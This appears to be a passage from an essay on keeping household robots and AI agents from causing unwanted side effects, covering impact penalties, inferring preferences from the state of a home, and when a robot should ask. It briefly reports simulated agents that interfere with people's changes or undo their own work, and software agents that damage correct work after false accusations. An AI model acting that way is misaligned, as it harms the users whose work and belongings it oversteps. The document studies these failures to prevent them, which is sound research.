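A robot that does not know what a thing means could avoid doing anything to it that cannot be undone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with two examples. A robot crossing a room should go round a vase that stands in its way, even if nobody mentioned the vase. But a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so a complete ban on irreversible actions would make it useless. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

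total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the robot's action has moved the world from a baseline, and *β* sets how heavily that change is penalised. Walking into the vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain, but the omelette is worth more than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

Krakovna and colleagues calculate *d* by averaging, over every possible state of the world, how much harder the robot has made that state to reach. After breaking the vase, the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

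The baseline is hard to choose. If the robot compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a robot with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the robot compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own work. In another test, a robot with this second baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their tests used only small, simplified grid worlds.

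Such a penalty would usually stop the robot from throwing out the ring or putting the cat in the oven. It resembles Cohen's case for keeping existing valuable things, but it also protects worthless things, since throwing out a used teabag is irreversible too. The penalty doesn't give a ring more weight because of whose it was. It also gives the robot no reason to catch a ring rolling towards the drain, since the ring would be lost anyway if the robot did nothing.

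The penalty may not prevent a swap. If the robot describes the world by the position and appearance of each object, replacing the grandmother's ring with the aunt's duplicate leaves that description unchanged, so *d* is zero. A designer could give every object its own identity, but then the penalty would also apply to replacing one tin of beans with another.

### What the state of a home reveals

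People have already arranged their homes to suit themselves, so a home contains some evidence about which changes they would mind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. If the vase is still whole, she has probably taken care not to break it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone who did not care about the vase would have broken it by now, and a 1% chance that someone who did care would have. The vase is then about ten times as likely to be whole if Alice cares (99% against 10%).

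Shah and colleagues' algorithm extends this reasoning to all the past actions that could have led to the present state. In simulation, a robot told only to reach a purple door went around the vase. The algorithm can also teach a robot what to do, which a penalty for change cannot. After finding two apples in a basket, the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more.

However, when the robot knew where Alice had started, it broke a vase that was far from any route she would have taken. She had never had a reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. When the robot did not know where she had started, it considered that she might have walked past the vase and left it alone.

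The cat's survival, like that of the vase in the middle of the room, is evidence of what people want. Farmers usually slaughter pigs raised for meat well before they are nine, so if a family could have cooked its cat but still has it at nine, that is good evidence that they do not plan to eat it. A ring that has been kept through three house moves is probably worth something to somebody, though people also move junk they have forgotten about. If the owner then tells the robot to empty the drawer that holds the ring, her instruction conflicts with what the robot has inferred. Shah and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot might do better to point out the conflict and ask.

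This method still learns from choices, even though the robot never sees anyone choose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a home as an implicit choice by the people who live there. For example, an untrodden carpet suggests that they have deliberately walked round it. Shah and colleagues also had to list the relevant features by hand and tell the robot exactly how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) used neural networks to work backwards from the present state, and tested this on simulated bodies learning to move. It achieved fairly good performance from a few snapshots, but concluded that such information cannot fully replace other guidance about the task.

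*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined a simpler kind of caution for software agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one test, the software around the agent blocked deletions and other irreversible steps until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time. This reduced over-correction by about 72%.

A household robot could similarly put everything it meant to discard in a box for a month, which would save the ring if somebody looked in the box. But a robot may not realise that polishing an antique or washing a child's blanket can do permanent damage, while a software agent's destructive commands are fairly easy to list. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that systems can learn which changes are irreversible from the order of what they observe. For example, a whole vase can become a broken one, but not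 the reverse. Learning when to ask may be harder, since none of the agents in that study learned to ask for clarification in new ambiguous tasks.

### Is uncertainty enough?

Russell could reply that these proposals mostly improve preference learning rather than replace it. His approach counts every preference a person has, including those about their pets and the dead. What people say, the norms they follow and how they arrange their homes are evidence of preferences in this broad sense. Because the machine he proposes is uncertain what people want, it has a reason to ask before doing something they might hate.

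This is a good answer to the charge that preference learning ignores relationships, because the granddaughter's wish to keep the ring counts as much as she thinks it should. But uncertainty can protect the ring only if the machine's model can represent what might be special about it.

Suppose a jeweller offers the owner 100 euros to exchange the ring for a perfect copy. One robot's model includes whether an object belonged to the owner's grandmother. This robot assigns a 10% chance that this history is worth 5,000 euros to the owner and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing to her. Another robot's model doesn't include this feature.

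| Decision | Expected gain if the model includes history | Expected gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Swap without asking | −400 euros | 100 euros |
| Ask, then decide | 90 euros minus the cost of asking | 100 euros minus the cost of asking |
| Keep the ring | 0 | 0 |

The robot whose model includes history will ask, unless it thinks the question would cause the granddaughter more than 90 euros' worth of trouble. The other robot will never ask, because it expects to make the swap whatever she says. It may be very unsure how much she cares about gold, colour or design, but the copy has the same gold, colour and design, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison. If *f* is an object's list of features and *w* is the weights she puts on them, *w* · *f*(ring) equals *w* · *f*(copy) for every possible *w*.

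The far-away vase shows the same limit. A robot that was unsure where Alice had started left the vase intact, but only because the researchers had made the number of broken vases one of its features. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty also protected the vase, without a hand-written list of features. Caution can therefore protect some things that a preference model leaves out, but not from a swap that the robot's description of the world also leaves out.

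A designer could have the robot assign each object an extra, unknown value that its visible features do not explain. The robot would then hesitate to swap the ring, but it would also hesitate to swap ordinary things like spoons. To avoid asking too many questions, it would need to know which things are likely to have a history that matters, such as rings, letters and worn soft toys. A language model could probably supply this general knowledge, which the robot could not have learned from this owner's choices. The robot would still miss a keepsake that looks like rubbish unless the owner mentioned it first.
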